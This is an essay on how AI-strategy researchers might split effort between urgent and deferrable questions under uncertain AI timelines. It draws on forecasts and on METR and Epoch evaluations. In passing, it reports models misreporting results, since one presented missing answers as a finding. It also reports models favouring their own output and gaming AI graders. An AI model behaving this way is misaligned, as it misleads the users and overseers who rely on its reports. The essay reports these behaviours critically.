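# How to allocate research effort when the arrival of transformative AI and AI strategic analysis is uncertain

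## What is being allocated, and what is uncertain?

Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale choices most affect the long-term future. Much of it now concerns the transition to advanced AI, and this part is also called AI strategy research. Researchers ask, for example, how an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself) might unfold, or how nations should govern resources in space. *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated, AI-relevant work of this kind. They cannot cover every question, so they have to choose among them without knowing when AI will transform the world or when it will do much of their analysis for them.

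Researchers were studying the timing problem before AI tools made it pressing. According to a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered macrostrategy, and it was a core focus of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Two researchers at the institute wrote about when to do work that reduces existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord compared work that gains from an early start with work that gains from waiting. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled the case in which nobody knows the deadline. Ord mentioned better tools only in passing, in a list of reasons why specific research might be worth more later. A decade later, AI help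 with research had become practical, and this reason had become central. Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, warned in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that once AI can do work on the later stages of the transition, its labour may far outweigh the work people do on them today. Several more essays on the subject followed in 2026.

### One institute, two questions

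Imagine an institute with 16 researchers and two questions to study. The checks question is which checks on state power would stop working if governments handed official work over to AI systems. Governments will decide in two years how much work to hand over, and they will want an answer. The space question is how nations could divide up the resources of other star systems and make the division last. It matters only after superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every intellectual task, makes those resources reachable.

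To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all 16 people could work on either question equally well, and a good answer, delivered in time, would be worth the same for both. The director allocates 16 researcher-years each year. A question's portfolio share is the fraction of that total it gets, so if four researchers work on the space question, its share is a quarter.

An answer is "delivered in time" if it exists by the question's need date, the latest date at which it can still affect the decision it is for. The need date often falls before the decision itself. If the governments vote in two years but their drafters settle the text after 18 months, the need date for the checks question is 18 months away, or sooner if officials need time to get used to an unfamiliar idea. Nobody knows the need date for the space question.

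### Two uncertain arrivals

Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord chose roughly this threshold as the one that matters for planning, because the change is likely to disrupt any plan that comes to fruition after it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, instead forecast AI that could automate essentially all the human activity behind scientific and technological advance, while the scenarios in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) depend on the full automation of AI research and development. Two people who name different years may therefore be forecasting different events. None of these thresholds is sharp. Ord compares the transition to hikers climbing into a cloud, who cannot say at which step they entered it but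 were right to rope themselves together beforehand.

In this field, "timelines" means a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Planning around that distribution instead of a single date can change a decision. In *Timelines to what?*, the forum writer tlevin (2026) describes someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that makes each later year of work 40% more useful. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and only the years before it count, the two options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the value. If the arrival date is spread over many possible years, the degree comes out slightly ahead. The single date leaves out scenarios in which AI arrives before graduation, and those in which the career lasts long enough for the degree to more than make up for the two years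 spent on it.

The arrival of AI strategic analysis is also uncertain. The term covers macrostrategy, forecasting and policy analysis that AI systems do themselves, or that people do with heavy AI help. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* gives examples, including automated analysis of public sources that would give everyone professional-grade political intelligence, and scenario planning on demand. A reader with experience of scenario planning objected that its main value often lies in getting the relevant people to think together, more than in the resulting document. If so, an AI system could write excellent scenarios and still not provide all the benefits of scenario planning.

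The early period lasts until such help has raised capacity for strategy research to about 100 times today's. At that point the field could do a year's worth of its current work in under four days, and the institute's 16 researchers would have the output of 1,600. The figure of 100 is a round number, and its exact value doesn't matter. Only research capacity determines when the period ends, whatever else AI has done by then, so the period might include enormous economic upheaval or hardly any.

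A question is early-stage if its need date falls within the early period and late-stage if it falls afterwards. The checks question is almost certainly early-stage, while the space question is probably late-stage. That makes the space question a candidate for punting, which means deliberately leaving a question to later researchers who will have more AI help. Punting is a decision about timing, so the director can think the space question immensely important and still punt on it.

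### Diminishing and logarithmic returns

The argument for punting depends on research having diminishing returns. Sixteen researchers working on one question will achieve less than 16 times as much as one, because the first makes the easiest and most obvious points and each newcomer finds less left to do.

Writers on research priorities often assume that returns diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of total work adds the same value. If a doubling adds 10 points, going from one researcher-year to two adds 10 points for one year of work. Going from eight to 16 also adds 10 points, but it takes eight researcher-years, or 1.25 points per year. The value of a little extra work is inversely proportional to the work already done, so an extra year is worth a hundredth as much once a hundred times as much work has been done.

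Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns to research effort. Suppose that the problems in a field range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many at each level, and that the harder ones are not systematically more valuable. Solving ten problems that need one researcher-year each takes 10 researcher-years, solving ten that need 10 each takes 100, and solving ten that need 100 each takes 1,000. Each batch has roughly the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before. He tested this in a spreadsheet, using a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. After 1,000 units of effort the marginal return was about a quarter of what it had been after 200, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of 1.4, rather than the 2 expected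 under the rule, because effort was concentrating on fewer and fewer unsolved problems. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9.

A single question of unknown difficulty behaves similarly, and Cotton-Barratt relies on this in his 2015 models. If the director thinks the space question is equally likely to take 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 researcher-years, then each tenfold increase in effort within that range adds 25 percentage points to the chance of an answer.

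Real fields fit the logarithmic rule loosely. Cotton-Barratt notes that new drugs have reached the US market at a roughly steady pace while research spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns predict this pattern, though other causes may contribute. He expects the rule to fail at the very start and the very end of a field, and cites a count of first-rate contributors to the sciences that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. Macrostrategy, with its few dozen people, looks more like a new field. Under a square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in work cuts the value of an extra year to a tenth, rather than to a hundredth as under the logarithmic rule, which weakens the case for deferring work.

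With logarithmic returns, the director can calculate a baseline split. The best split makes an extra researcher-year equally valuable on either question, since otherwise moving someone to the other question would help. If *c* researchers work on checks and *s* on space, and the questions have importance *C* and *S*, the condition is *C*/*c* = *S*/*s*. If the questions are equally important, each gets eight researchers. If the space question were three times as important, it would get 12 and the checks question four. Expecting later AI work will change this baseline split.

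The best allocation also depends on other people's work. If outsiders had already put 24 researcher-years into the checks question and none into space, the institute should spend its whole first year on space, because space would still be the less explored question after 16 researcher-years. This is one reason to consider the whole community's portfolio, as Forethought recommends, and not only one's own.

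### Three orders of arrival

The value of the institute's work on the space question depends on how much other work the question receives before its need date. Suppose eight people study it for five years, or 40 researcher-years, before AI strategic analysis arrives and multiplies their output by 100. They then produce 800 researcher-years' worth of analysis a year, or about 67 a month. If returns are logarithmic, one extra researcher-year today has the following values.

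| When AI strategic analysis arrives | Total work by the need date, in researcher-years | Value of an extra researcher-year today, compared with no AI help in time |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before the need date | 4,040 | 1% |
| One year before | 840 | 5% |
| One month before | 107 | 37% |
| After the need date | 40 | 100% |

These calculations assume that AI work is as good as human work and that the people who need the tools can get them.

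The last column shows differences in leverage, which is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if a given scenario occurs. Forethought separates leverage from the scenario's probability, and a planner needs both. A scenario with a 20% chance and four times the leverage of its 80% alternative deserves equal weight, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

If AI strategic analysis arrives well before transformative AI, the space question is near the top of the table, and human work on it today is worth little except where it helps later researchers do better. Work on the checks question keeps nearly all its value, because 18 months leaves little time for AI help to arrive. Forethought calls a similar path "epistemics first". In it, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it can carry out very large tasks on its own. On that path, Forethought would lay the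 groundwork now for plans that need ambitious coordination, and would guard against AI assistants that mislead their users.

Transformative AI and AI strategic analysis could also arrive at about the same time. In Forethought's "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, so the capacity for analysis and the need for it would appear almost together. In theory, even a month's lead yields more analysis than the eight researchers produced in five years. But people must still read the results, trust them and act on them, and a month is little time for that, so answers to the decisions that fall within those weeks are worth preparing in advance. Forethought prioritizes preparing to automate safety research and perhaps a coordinated slowdown that would lengthen the critical period. It would leave preparation for many other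 changes to a world that already has superintelligent AI, so some late-stage questions can be left until later even if the two arrive together.

Transformative AI could also arrive before AI that can do good strategic analysis. Forethought's "turbocharged economy" comes close to this scenario: AI drives growth in many industries and speeds up research, but research still needs people, and governments may struggle to keep up. AI could be strong at engineering long before it is good at conceptual work, and 80,000 Hours considers it unwise to count on early automation of macrostrategy because AI abilities develop so unevenly. A single company might also have excellent strategic tools that nobody outside it can use. Decisions made after transformative AI arrives but before AI strategic analysis is available can draw only on answers people have already worked out, so research on those decisions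 keeps its full value. If superintelligence takes several years longer than transformative AI, AI analysis could come too late for the economic upheaval but still in time for decisions about how to divide the stars.

People can influence the order as well as forecast it. Forethought suggests investing in some kinds of AI before others, and speeding up or slowing down their adoption, so that tools for understanding and coordination come early. The director could therefore use the 16 researchers to help good AI strategic analysis arrive sooner, as well as to work on the two questions.

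## When might transformative AI and useful AI strategic analysis arrive, and in which order?

### Forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, Ord argues that when well-informed people continue to disagree, most people should not pick a side but should use a distribution wide enough to include most of the informed views.

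A forecaster with a narrow range of years has to believe that nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong. Many of those people are just as able and have evidence from other fields, and when two equally good judges disagree, each is about equally likely to be closer to the truth. Many experts also give much wider ranges than the single years people associate with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading figure among those who expect AI soon, has published his distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this distribution by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later,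 so someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

Ord's own distribution is wider still. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

Another reason for humility is that these forecasts have changed so much that the forecasters can't have known the date well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. AI researchers' expected wait for machines that outperform people at every task fell by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Ord's argument doesn't establish exactly how wide the distribution should be, though, and a reader with good reason to trust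 one forecasting method over another can narrow it.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives later dates. In April and May, the institute asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. For example, if a panellist thinks there is an 80% chance of arrival this century, the year by which they consider arrival as likely as not is the 62.5th percentile of their forecast under the assumption, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

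| Forecaster | Event | Median | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Breadth of ability, with a few gaps allowed |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | Power and effects on the world |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | The last remote tasks that need people |
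| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this century | 2047 | The single hardest occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | The same |

Part of the spread comes from these definitions. If AI overtook professionals in 199 of 200 occupations by 2035 and in the last one by 2050, Kokotajlo's event might have happened in 2035, while the event forecast by the institute's panel would not happen until 2050. Ord's threshold could come earlier than either, because AI that was excellent at research and poor at family law could still double the rate of technological progress. But Kokotajlo and Ord also disagree about how fast AI will progress. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything is eight years before Ord's median for AI that doubles the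 rate of technological progress, even though AI as capable as Kokotajlo describes would probably have that effect soon after it arrived.

### What the evidence of late 2026 adds

All these forecasts date from before November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two reports on how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured time horizons on tasks that mostly involve software. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time over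 the whole record at 196.5 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year.

METR measures a trend in ability and doesn't forecast a date. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would go from 27 hours to a full working year of 2,000 hours in 6.2 doublings, reaching that length in about autumn 2028. A model with that horizon would still fail half of year-long tasks, and the projection covers work whose results someone can check.

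Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than METR's tasks. He compares projections of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds that the projected horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI sees internally and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would mean a delay of only five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, with OpenAI's internal horizon rising much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

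The other METR report concerns the speed of AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

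Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. A toy calculation shows how doubling the speed of research could lead to such an early date. If AI now makes research twice as fast, and each block of progress that used to take 12 months doubles the speed again, the next block takes six months, the one after it three, then one and a half, and the infinite series adds up to 12 months. If the multiplier is *r* instead of 2, the total is 12/(*r* − 1) months. Across METR's interval, the total ranges from six months, when *r* is 3, to 40 months, when *r* is 1.3. No real process speeds up for ever, and a shortage of chips or growing difficulty in finding improvements could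 end the acceleration early. Mowshowitz reports that METR has not seen any such bottleneck so far.

He also writes that the assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines. How far it should move someone depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if transformative AI were close. Ord gave about a 10% chance of arrival within three years, or odds of one to nine. If the November evidence is three times as likely in the early scenarios as in the later ones, the odds become three to nine, and the chance rises to 25%. If it is ten times as likely, the chance rises to 53%. Reaching 90% would require evidence 81 times as likely in the early scenarios. Even a reader who finds METR's reports impressive should therefore probably keep substantial probability on the 2030s and beyond.

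### How well AI does strategic work now

We can't tell from these dates when AI will be able to help much with strategy. Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do its own work, which resembles that of the institute with 16 researchers. Both choose questions about AI, gather data and write up what they find. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do his job. They failed every task he gave them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

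The larger test followed in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six leading models each tried 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

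The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A model's score was the share of marking-list items its work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. Models may satisfy the easier items first, and if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

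Most of the failures were errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it capped their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Despite having many examples of Epoch's house style to learn from, Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that it communicated little. Models did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clear.

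Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

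That preference matters for strategy because a researcher who can't tell a good report from a mediocre one can't improve by revising, and an institute can't leave an AI system to choose among 100 drafts if the system chooses badly. METR's November tests included the same kind of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of macrostrategy consists of weighing arguments that no experiment will settle, so the philosophy task may be the closest anyone has come to measuring the skill the field needs most.

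Epoch's scores probably understate the pace of change. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will keep showing failures on the rest. The ban on human help also makes the test harder than this question requires, because AI-assisted work by people counts too. A report that meets 82% of the standard could save a researcher time if its mistakes are easy to find and correct.

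Research on business strategy also emphasizes people and AI working together. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, which introduces a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, looks forward to "thoughtful partitioning, integration, and governance" of the work rather than to automation alone. It also finds that clear methods for getting good strategic decisions out of language models are still lacking. Researchers who advise on the long-term future will find such methods harder to develop than companies will, because companies eventually learn whether a strategy made money, while these researchers may never learn whether their advice was right.

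### Does the case of mathematics carry over?

Progress in mathematics suggests that today's scores are a poor guide to what AI will soon be able to do. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also credits the model with helping to solve mathematical problems that had long been open. A group that decided in July 2025 to leave problems of Tier 4 difficulty for later would have had to wait only 14 months.

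If strategy followed the same path, Epoch's tests and METR's judgement tasks would soon look as dated as the 5% does now. But mathematics has a large advantage in training, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for success and a program can check millions of mathematical answers without anyone reading them. Newsroom America's report contrasts this with work such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody can define success precisely or confirm it quickly.

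Checking also helps when people use a model. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. After 3,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one proof is correct, and a proof checker can identify it with almost no effort. Suppose instead that the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of writing an excellent analysis of how to divide up the resources of other star systems. After 3,000 attempts, it has probably written at least one, but a researcher who spent an hour on each would need a year and a half to read them all, and might then choose one that is persuasive but wrong.

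Some strategic work is closer to mathematics than this. An AI system could list every law that requires an official's signature, to find out which checks on state power would fail if governments handed official work to AI, and a lawyer could verify a sample in an afternoon. Claims about mathematical models of bargaining can be proved. Forecasting is in between, since a forecast about whether a bill will pass by March can be checked, but only in March, and a forecast about 2060 provides no useful training signal. Mathematics is a fair precedent for the parts of the institute's work whose answers can be checked in these ways.

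For the rest, the question is whether skill at checkable work carries over to work that nobody can check. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, which suggests that some of it does. Fable 5.2's 82% also suggests this. If the two rounds of Epoch's test are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in under a month. But OpenAI's new model scored no better than its predecessor, so new releases don't always improve at this sort of work.

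Macrostrategy researchers might be easier for AI to outperform than mathematicians, because macrostrategy has a short history and only a few dozen researchers, whereas mathematicians have been refining their methods for centuries. But if people can't tell which of two strategic analyses is right, they will also have trouble telling when AI has become better than they are at strategic analysis. The institute might therefore have good AI analysis before it has good reason to rely on it.

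Mathematics therefore shows how quickly AI can overtake a field once developers have a good training signal, but it is much weaker evidence of when they will have one for strategy.

### When could research capacity grow a hundredfold?

*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on priorities in AI strategy research, gives an "eyeballed guess" that this hundredfold increase, and so the end of the early period, is five years away, or perhaps anywhere between 1.5 and 15. The essay adds a month or two for the new capacity to produce results. The guess isn't based on a model or a survey, but it implies a growth rate that can be compared with other evidence.

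A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so capacity would have to double every nine months to get there in five years. The early end of the range requires a doubling every 2.7 months, and the late end one every 27 months. METR's time horizons, which double every 3.6 months, would grow a hundredfold in two years. But research output may not grow with the time horizon, because a model that can write a week-long program for a person might still choose the wrong question to study.

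The work that people must still do themselves is a tighter limit. If researchers must do 10% of the work, such as choosing the question and judging the answer, their output can rise at most tenfold, even if AI does the other 90% instantly. To raise it a hundredfold, they would have to cut their share to 1%. On a study that now takes 1,000 hours, people could spend only ten, including the time spent reading the result and deciding whether to believe it. Given how models did at picking out key findings and scoring arguments, that seems some way off.

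Growth in the number of researchers could make up some of the difference. The essay predicts that more people will work on AI strategy and that their tools will improve. Ten times as many researchers, each ten times as productive, would also increase capacity a hundredfold. A field of a few dozen people could grow to a few hundred fairly quickly if governments and universities became alarmed enough. Reaching 100 times today's capacity in five years looks much more plausible with this growth than with AI help alone.

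### Which is likely to come first?

There are good reasons to expect AI strategic analysis before transformative AI. Strategy research is desk work, and a small group of enthusiastic users could adopt a capable model within days of its release. Doubling the rate of technological progress requires laboratories, factories and regulators to change how they work, which usually takes years. *Which questions can't we punt?* generally assumes that AI progress is somewhat continuous, so small transformations tend to come before the corresponding big ones. It predicts that the early period will end before superintelligence arrives unless progress is extremely abrupt.

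Some definitions of transformative AI nearly determine the order. AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, could also do strategic analysis, unless strategy were one of the few exceptions. Ord's threshold leaves more room for transformative AI to arrive first, because AI could double technological progress through engineering and laboratory science while remaining a poor judge of political or philosophical arguments.

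AI companies also have much stronger reasons to automate their own research than to automate macrostrategy. Their research involves a lot of code, and experiments often produce a number that shows whether a change helped. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, even though Epoch found that models design experiments badly. People at the companies can supply the judgement while AI does more and more of the engineering. If this is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, AI could transform the world while its advice on how to handle the transformation is still mediocre.

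Whether it is enough depends on how far AI research can go without good judgement. Choosing a research direction is one of the hard-to-verify tasks on which AI has improved more slowly. If faster progress soon depends on choosing well, weak judgement will hold back AI research too, and the developers who fix it will probably improve strategic analysis at the same time. If running thousands of small experiments can substitute for choosing well, engineering can advance much faster than strategic analysis. Strategy researchers have no such substitute, because they can't try 1,000 ways of governing space and see which one lasts.

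Current models have uneven abilities, which makes it harder to assume that AI capabilities will all arrive together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Astra led by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Those gaps are small, and all of them are in fields with checkable answers. The gap was much larger on real work. Hong found GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks, though they are roughly level on the index. A model's general score is therefore weak evidence of when AI will be good at strategy.

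Writers who have used the newest models describe similar unevenness. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe and presumably harder for users to notice. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence but very low wisdom. He finds it good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. These are impressions of individual models, and the next release may behave differently. Still, skill at pleasing graders is a particular problem for strategy research, where *Which questions can't we punt?* warns that early AI systems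 could bury researchers in "convincing-seeming slop" instead of helping them.

Help may also arrive in stages. The essay suggests that AI might automate strategic research within a fixed set of concepts before it can devise good new ones. Suppose the institute had decided who counts as a party to an agreement about distant star systems. AI might then compare thousands of possible agreements in a week, a hundredfold increase in the institute's capacity. But someone would first have to decide whether an AI system that can copy itself a million times counts as one party or a million, and more computing power may not help much with that.

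The published guesses allow a rough estimate of which will arrive first. The estimate assumes a 25% chance that AI strategic analysis arrives in 1.5 years, a 50% chance that it takes five and a 25% chance that it takes 15. The essay gives these dates but not these probabilities. Ord's distribution implies roughly a 95% chance that transformative AI arrives more than 1.5 years from now, an 80% chance that it takes more than five and perhaps a 45% chance that it takes more than 15. If the two arrivals are independent, the probability that analysis comes first is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.45, or 75%.

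The two arrival dates aren't independent, because faster AI progress would bring both forward. This somewhat raises the chance that analysis comes first. If AI strategic analysis takes 15 years, AI progress has probably been slow, so transformative AI is likely to be late as well. The lead might still be too short to use, so this chance doesn't settle whether a plan should count on help arriving in time. Using Kokotajlo's dates in the same calculation would lower the chance to about half, but it would combine views that don't fit together. Someone who expects expert-level AI in 2030 should also expect AI strategic analysis around then, rather than adopt a five-year guess from people who may have slower progress in mind.

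The most informative results over the next year or two may come from the tasks on which models now do worst. If models begin to meet Epoch's standard for research design, or to score philosophical arguments as well as people do, while AI companies still rely on human researchers to choose their experiments, that would be a good sign that strategic analysis will arrive first. If AI research keeps accelerating and those scores barely move, transformative AI would become much more likely to arrive first.

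## Which questions can be left to AI-assisted researchers?

### The just-in-time argument

Nobody knows whether AI strategic analysis will arrive before transformative AI, but planners can still ask which questions can safely wait for it. *Which questions can't we punt?*, by Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, discusses this. The five-year guess for the end of the early period also comes from this essay, which Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posted on the EA Forum in February 2026.

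They argue that AI strategy has more open questions than its researchers have time to answer, but that at some point AI help and growing interest from other people will greatly increase the capacity to answer them. The research that someone adds today may then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless it helps people before that point or makes the AI help come sooner or work better. Under this "just-in-time" perspective, researchers should start with whatever people need to know for the decisions they will face before then.

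Suppose the institute spends all of 2027 on the space question, and AI help multiplies its output by 100 in 2031. Starting early only gives the institute an answer it can use between 2027 and 2031. Having the answer early is worth very little if nobody makes decisions about distant star systems in those years.

Nick Bostrom applied the same reasoning to philosophy and mathematics in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 29*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out his premise that a discovery makes information arrive sooner than it otherwise would. The discoverer therefore deserves credit only for the time gained, which may be worth much less than the information. Bostrom quotes a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. He recommends working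 on time-sensitive problems and leaving timeless ones to better-equipped successors, human or machine. In an interview with Johnathan Bi, he says that since his late teens he has thought of philosophy as having a deadline.

In 2014, Bostrom counted strategic analysis among the work worth doing early. Vaintrob and her co-authors apply his reasoning to strategic analysis itself, because AI may soon do much of it too.

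A bolder planner might work only on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and leave everything else for later. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make all other preparation useless, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, there is little point in paying more people to search for drugs by hand. But they argue that some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help, and that some solutions will stop being available before then.

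Vaintrob and colleagues are less sweeping. They would assume by default that a late-stage question should wait, unless there is a positive reason to think it is timely. It isn't enough that a research area is important and few people work on it. They would still put a little effort into a first attempt at the questions they postpone, in case they have misjudged the timing.

They also don't think the strategy for the next few years is settled and only needs carrying out. For instance, they think no one knows whether the AI industry will shrink to a handful of companies, or which institutions will weaken first. To find more such questions, they suggest imagining that you are a year into an intelligence explosion and things have gone badly wrong, then listing what you wish you had understood earlier.

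### A test based on need dates

The argument depends on three dates: when people could finish an answer without much more AI help (*H*), the need date (*N*), and when an AI-assisted answer would reach whoever makes the decision (*A*). Human work on the question matters if its result is ready by the need date and the AI-assisted answer comes too late. The value of working on it now is therefore

importance × probability that *H* ≤ *N* < *A*.

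*A* may be much later than the release of a capable model. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that procurement rules and privacy concerns could keep advanced AI out of government offices at important moments, and that officials may be slow to trust it.

Suppose the director thinks that an AI-assisted answer to the space question will be ready in 2028 (30%), 2031 (40%) or 2036 (30%). The need date could be 2029 (20%), 2033 (50%) or 2040 (30%). It could be as early as 2029 if, for example, a new treaty settles the matter. The institute's staff could finish their own answer by the end of 2028. Suppose for now that the need date is independent of when the AI-assisted answer is ready.

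If the need date is 2029 (probability 0.2), human work matters unless AI help comes in 2028, so this case adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If it is 2033 (probability 0.5), human work matters only if AI help doesn't come until 2036, so this case adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If it is 2040, AI help always comes first, so this case adds nothing. The total is 0.29, so work on the space question today has 29% of the value it would have if no AI help were coming.

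By contrast, lawmakers will certainly need the answer to another question in 2029, when they review how much official work governments have handed over to AI. Human work on this question matters unless AI help comes in 2028, so the probability that it matters is 0.70. If the two questions are equally important, work on the review question is worth about 2.4 times as much as work on the space question. The director should still choose the space question if it is more than 2.4 times as important, or if the available researchers are more than 2.4 times as good at it. Many people who study the long-term future would say that the division of the stars is easily that much more important, so they won't change subjects because of this test alone.

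When people could finish matters just as much. If both answers took until 2030, the value of the space work would fall to 0.15, and work on the review question would be worth nothing because that answer is needed sooner.

Like the arrivals of transformative AI and AI strategic analysis, these dates probably aren't independent. Pairing them differently changes the results a lot, even though the probability of each date stays the same.

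| How the dates go together | Space question | Review question |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest need dates always go with the earliest AI help | 0 | 0.70 |
| An even mixture of that pattern and independence | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Independent | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| The need comes before AI help as often as these probabilities allow | 0.50 | 0.70 |

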